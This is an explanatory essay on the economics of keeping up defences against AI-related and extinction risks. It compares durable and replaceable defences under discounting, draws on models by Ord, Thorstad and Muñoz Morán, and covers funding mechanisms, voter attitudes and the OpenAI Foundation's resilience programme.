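A legislature that writes a permanent duty into law, or a foundation that fills a warehouse, commits somebody to paying for decades. Whether this is a good bargain depends heavily on how long the danger lasts, because some defences are cheap to buy and expensive to keep, while others are the reverse. Economists compare them by converting each future payment into its present cost, the amount an owner would have to set aside today to cover it. At a discount rate r, a payment of X due in t years has a present cost of

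X / (1 + r)^t

If money set aside earns 3% a year after inflation, a dollar due in ten years costs about 74 cents today, and a dollar due in fifty years costs 23 cents.

### Two defences that protect equally well

In this example, defence A costs $1 million, and its owner has to replace it every five years. Defence B costs $3 million and lasts as long as its owner spends 3% of that price, or $90,000, on upkeep each year. The 3% figure is the middle of the 2 to 4% range that the US National Research Council suggested for public buildings.

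If the danger lasts ten years, A's owner buys A today and again after five years, at a present cost of 1 + 1/1.03^5 = 1.86. B's owner pays 3 today and 0.09 at the end of each year. Ten yearly payments of 1 have a present cost of (1 − 1.03^−10)/0.03 = 8.53, so B's present cost is 3 + 0.09 × 8.53 = 3.77, about twice that of A.

Over fifty years, A's owner buys it ten times, and the present cost of each purchase is 0.863 times that of the one before. A's total is (1 − 1.03^−50)/(1 − 1.03^−5) = 5.62. Fifty yearly payments of 1 have a present cost of 25.73, so B costs 3 + 0.09 × 25.73 = 5.32 and is now slightly cheaper. If the danger never ends, A costs 1/(1 − 1.03^−5) = 7.28 and B costs 3 + 0.09/0.03 = 6.

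The choice reverses because B costs more at the start but less each year. A costs an average of 0.2 a year, 0.11 more than B's upkeep. Without discounting, that saving would cover B's price of 3 in about 27 years. At a 3% discount rate it takes roughly 40 years, because A's later purchases are worth less in today's money, while B's owner pays most of the cost at the start.

Buyers can sometimes choose a defence without knowing how long the danger will last. Reusable respirators, for example, cost less up front than a six-month supply of disposable masks.

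### What can reverse the choice again

The discount rate matters almost as much as the length of the danger.

| Discount rate | Ten years (A / B) | Fifty years (A / B) | No end date (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 / 3.85 | 8.08 / 6.53 | 20.60 / 12.00 |
| 3% | 1.86 / 3.77 | 5.62 / 5.32 | 7.28 / 6.00 |
| 5% | 1.78 / 3.69 | 4.22 / 4.64 | 4.62 / 4.80 |

A is cheaper than B at discount rates above about 4.6%, even if the danger never ends. The US Army Corps of Engineers used 2.25% for its levees west of the Mississippi, a rate that favours durable defences. A company that expects its investments to earn 10% would never choose B. A government and a company can therefore agree about the danger and the defences but still sensibly buy different ones.

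Obsolescence also favours A. Suppose a new kind of attack has a 5% chance each year of making the defence useless, in which case the owner has to buy an updated version at the same price. If the risk lasts indefinitely, B's expected yearly cost rises from 0.09 to 0.09 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.24, which raises its present cost from 6 to 11. A's present cost rises only from 7.28 to about 8.02, because its owner would soon have replaced it anyway.

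The two cost the same when the yearly chance of obsolescence is about 1.5%, or an average useful life of 67 years. A concrete wall might stay useful that long, unlike an email filter. A never-ending danger therefore justifies buying durable defences only if the danger stays much the same, but AI risk is changing quickly.

### How long a reduction in risk lasts

These sums assume that somebody always pays for upkeep. Philosophers who study human extinction have modelled what a protective measure achieves if its effect is temporary. Toby Ord proposed a simple model, which Adamczewski and David Thorstad developed. It gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and assumes that nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that equals the value of only four centuries. In the basic version, a protective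 measure cuts the risk only in the present century.

A century is a poor unit for measuring how long AI policies last. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán used years instead and let the effect of an intervention last for any number of them. He calls this duration persistence. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, whereas a space shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years.

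In one of his examples, the yearly risk of extinction is about 0.22% for a century (a one in five chance in total) and 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. Most of that value comes from humanity's slightly higher chance of reaching the long, safe period that follows.

He also calculated the value of a much weaker measure that lowers the yearly risk by one part in 10,000. The table converts some of his results into days of the world as it was in 2023, assuming that each year of human life stays equally valuable.

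| Persistence | Value if the risk stays the same (days) | Value if the risk later falls (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 3 |
| 50 years | 1.7 | 32 |
| 500 years | 11 | 76 |
| 2,000 years | 16 | 114 |

Extending the effect from 5 years to 50 makes the measure nearly ten times as valuable, whether the risk stays the same or later falls. Extending it from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by only six if the risk stays the same, and by just over two if it later falls. The later years add less because protection in the year 2400, for example, matters only if humanity has survived until then. If the risk falls, most of the danger has also passed by that time.

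Muñoz Morán suspects that a measure rarely makes a difference for more than fifty years. Political and technological changes weaken its effects, and somebody else might well have taken the same step a few years later. He hasn't measured this, but fifty years seems a generous estimate for most of the defences against AI misuse that people are now buying.

His model also assumes that each measure works fully until it suddenly stops, but many defences fade gradually. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the effect lasts, it averts about 50 × 0.1 = 5 points of risk over fifty years. If it fades by 20% a year, the yearly reductions are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, which add up to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 points.

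| Effect lost each year | Risk averted over 10 years (points) | Risk averted over 50 years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Adding up yearly risks slightly overstates the benefit, because a catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once. If the risk starts at 0.3% a year, the lasting measure reduces the total risk by 4.4 percentage points, not 5.

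Over ten years, the lasting measure averts just over twice as much risk as one that fades by 20% a year, and over fifty years it averts ten times as much. If the owner can prevent the fading by spending 20% of the original price each year, the total cost over fifty years is about six times that price, with future spending discounted at 3% a year. Ten times the protection for six times the cost is a good deal if the owner doesn't discount future safety. An owner who also discounts safety at 3% gets roughly the same protection for the money with or without the upkeep.

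Preventive measures decay too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, each after about thirty years. While a treaty lasts, governments have to pay inspectors and keep negotiating over new weapons. An AI treaty would probably need updating more often, because the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A fair comparison of a treaty with a stockpile would include the upkeep of both.

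### Is protection worth less if the danger never ends?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a greater and longer-lasting danger of extinction often justifies less spending. On Ord's model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times the value of one century, however high the risk is. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth no more than halving it from 2% to 1%, because in the riskier world humanity would probably not survive many more centuries after this one. Eliminating the risk for N centuries is worth only the value of N centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

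In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of their model, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. They left out other causes of extinction and assumed that the reduction would last through every future century. The table shows Thorstad's revised figures.

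| Total extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life if the reduction is permanent | Cost if it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

A permanent reduction is five times as good as a temporary one when the total risk is 20%, and a hundred times as good when it is 1%. Upkeep therefore matters most when the world is otherwise fairly safe. Thorstad doubts that people alive now can do much about risks a thousand centuries away, so he considers the right-hand column more realistic.

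People who still put a very high value on reducing extinction risk usually argue that the risk will soon fall permanently. If humanity learns to manage its new technologies, survivors of the present dangers could have a very long future. Suppose the risk is 20% per century now and will later drop to 0.1%. In Thorstad's version of this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries if the drop comes next century, about 8 if the dangerous period lasts five centuries, and only 0.4 if it lasts twenty.

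The reply therefore holds only if the danger ends fairly soon, and Thorstad considers the evidence for that weak. It is thin, because nobody has seen a civilisation get through such a period. But even a modest chance that the reply is right makes protection valuable. If there is a 10% chance that the danger ends after this century and a 90% chance that it never does, the same cut is worth about two centuries, twenty times its value if the danger is certain to last.

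Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is vastly more valuable than anything else. The ordinary case for protection still holds. A respirator stock that saves a million people in a pandemic is worth having even if another disaster ends civilisation 300 years later.

Smaller disasters may also continue after the risk of extinction has fallen. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become persistent. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. AI agents make systems that were already like this faster and less predictable. Each incident could cost from millions to billions of dollars, and Jackson thinks countries that limit these losses could overtake rivals that developed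 advanced AI first.

Planners can set a different time horizon for each defence instead of relying on a single forecast of when AI risk will end. Ten years may be reasonable for a defence against one dangerous AI ability, such as helping someone make a particular pathogen. Backups and practised staff are also useful against ordinary accidents, so it makes sense to budget for them indefinitely.

### Ways to pay for upkeep

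Yearly budgets are the most flexible way to pay, because a government can stop as soon as the danger has passed, but it can also stop too early, as the US government did with its shelter supplies. A legal duty on owners to maintain what they built is harder to drop, but inspectors have to check that they comply.

Fees can make the people who create a risk pay for protection against it. Swiss builders who don't provide a shelter pay towards public ones, and a levy on AI companies could work similarly. At 0.2% of $100 billion in revenue, it would raise $200 million a year, about enough to maintain reusable respirators for all 50 million essential workers in the United States. The levy would raise more as AI use grew. But politicians can divert a levy to other purposes, and an agency that depends on one may hesitate to restrict the companies that pay it.

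An endowment is a fund that pays for upkeep out of its investment returns.

endowment needed = yearly upkeep / yearly return after inflation

At a return of 3%, maintaining a $100 million stock that loses 10% of its value a year requires an endowment of $333 million. If the cost of upkeep rises 1% a year faster than other prices, the endowment has to be $500 million. Without that rise, a stock of the same size that loses only 1% a year requires $33 million. Endowments are therefore practical for slowly decaying assets such as shelters and data archives, but very expensive for software that needs constant maintenance.

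Donors may also worry that the fund will outlast the danger and still be buying masks decades after the threat has ended. They can deal with this in the fund's rules, for example by letting trustees move the money to another hazard after an independent review.

### Do voters care about preparedness?

Yearly budgets depend on politicians, who may see little benefit in work that nobody notices. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US government spending on natural disasters with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

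Later surveys suggest that voters aren't indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention stayed ahead after people had read arguments for both sides, and most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred it. The sample wasn't random, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 49-point lead.

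People can favour prevention in a survey without paying for it. Gilens and colleagues therefore reminded people that more spending might mean higher taxes, and also looked at real votes. American ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They also describe an earlier survey by Bechtel and Mannino, in which people divided $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median share for preparedness was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino saw signs of public opposition to long-term investment in their results, while Gilens and colleagues see support. The nearly even split fits support better, since the federal government spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention.

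The election results and the surveys are compatible if voters want prevention but don't hear about it. Relief follows a disaster already in the news, whereas few people know how much their government spent on preparing. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Another study that Gilens and colleagues cite found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* advises legislators that funding preparedness could help them get re-elected. That goes further than the evidence, which comes mostly from surveys and hypothetical candidates.

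Upkeep probably gets less political support than preparedness in general. The 2021 survey described prevention as spending ahead to prevent a future disaster, which covers both building a new flood wall and repairing an old one. Politicians can get publicity by opening a new wall, but repairs attract little. If lack of publicity is the problem, governments could help by publishing the condition of each major defence every year, so voters can see when it gets worse.

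### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

Foundations don't face voters, so they could pay for work that politicians neglect. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation. When Zaremba announced its resilience programme in 2026, he wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It expects to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year. It plans to invest $25 billion in the longer term, but that sum covers medical research as well as resilience.

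The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba's essay calls resilience "a permanent discipline" but doesn't give the share of the money that will pay for upkeep, or name anyone who will take over when the grants end. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed the essay as its latest news on the programme. When the foundation made its first grants under its present name, it had not said how quickly it would spend the $25 billion, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

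The share of its money that the foundation should reserve for upkeep depends on what it buys. If an asset loses a fraction d of its value each year and its owner always restores it, the present value of upkeep with no end date is d/r times the purchase price, where r is the discount rate. Upkeep is then d/(r + d) of the total cost. The table shows this share at a 3% discount rate.

| Value lost each year | Upkeep's share over 10 years | Over 50 years | With no end date |
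|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| 3% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 46% | 72% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 84% | 87% |

Suppose the foundation sets aside half of the $25 billion for resilience and buys assets that lose 10% of their value a year. To maintain them permanently, it could buy only about $2.9 billion worth and would have to keep the other $9.6 billion for upkeep. Even if the danger lasted only ten years, nearly half the money should go to upkeep.

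Some grants pay for work that nobody has to maintain, such as a study of how chatbots affect teenagers, though its findings may become outdated. For other work, the foundation could leave upkeep to governments or companies, provided they have agreed to pay. Zaremba's own example of electricity shows how this can work. Underwriters Laboratories charges manufacturers to test their electrical products, and experts revise the National Electrical Code every three years. Both have lasted more than a century without depending on one donor.

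The foundation plans for upkeep in at least one other programme. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million to create and preserve scientific datasets. The foundation could easily make a similar promise for resilience by stating in each grant what the project will cost to run after the grant ends and who has agreed to pay.

OpenAI, the company, is separately spending on what is largely a running cost. In September 2026, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for essential services. This could help organisations such as hospitals a great deal while it lasts. But if the subsidy ends, those that rely on the tools will have to pay full price or do without, so they should ask how long the discount will last before they dismiss the staff who used to do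 the work.

Another weakness is that much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. A serious AI disaster could lower their price just when the foundation most needed to spend. The foundation could reduce this risk by moving several years of upkeep money into government bonds.

### The case for buying later

Since defences decay and may become obsolete, a buyer could save money by waiting. Postponing a purchase by a year saves the interest on the price, a year's depreciation and any fall in the price itself. If these are r, d and g as shares of the price K, and the defence would prevent damage L in an emergency that has a yearly chance h, waiting a year makes sense when

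(r + d + g) × K > h × L

If a defence costs $100 million, depreciates by 10% a year and falls in price by 5% a year, waiting a year to buy it saves $18 million at a 3% discount rate. With a 2% yearly chance of an emergency, having the defence this year is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least $900 million of damage in an emergency. If the defence instead depreciated by 1% a year and its price stayed steady, the threshold would be $200 million. Buying now is therefore much harder to justify for defences that age quickly, and AI could strengthen the case for waiting by making software and medical products cheaper to develop.

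Waiting to buy B also lets a government learn how long the danger will last. Suppose everyone will know in ten years whether AI risk is over or will continue indefinitely. The government can buy the cheap defence A for those ten years and switch to B only if the danger continues. This costs 1.86 if the danger ends and 1.86 + 6/1.03^10 = 6.33 if it continues. Buying B at once costs 3.77 if the danger ends and 6 if it continues. B therefore has the lower expected cost only if the government is at least 85% sure that the danger will continue. At even odds, starting with A costs an expected 4.09, compared with 4.88 for B.

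Waiting works only because A protects people in the meantime. If the yearly chance of an emergency is 2%, a government that waits with no defence has an 18% chance of facing one within ten years. It may then have to buy in a panic, as Canada and its provinces did in 2020.

The strongest objection is that some defences take years to build. The US government's freeze-dried smallpox vaccine arrived about seven years after the last frozen doses expired, and the engineers who restarted Fogbank production had planned on two years just to relearn the process. The buyer of a defence that takes eight years to build has to decide now, based on the danger eight years ahead. Societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but Zaremba thinks they have only years to become resilient to AI, and so must build defences alongside it.

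Buyers can often pay for part of a defence now and put off the rest. Designs, permits and trained staff usually take a long time to obtain but cost far less than the finished defence. Suppose a vaccine plant takes eight years and $100 million to complete, and the first five years go on design and permits that cost $5 million. Once the design and permits are finished, a government can put off spending the other $95 million and remain three years from a working plant, as long as it pays somebody to keep the designs up to date and the permits valid.
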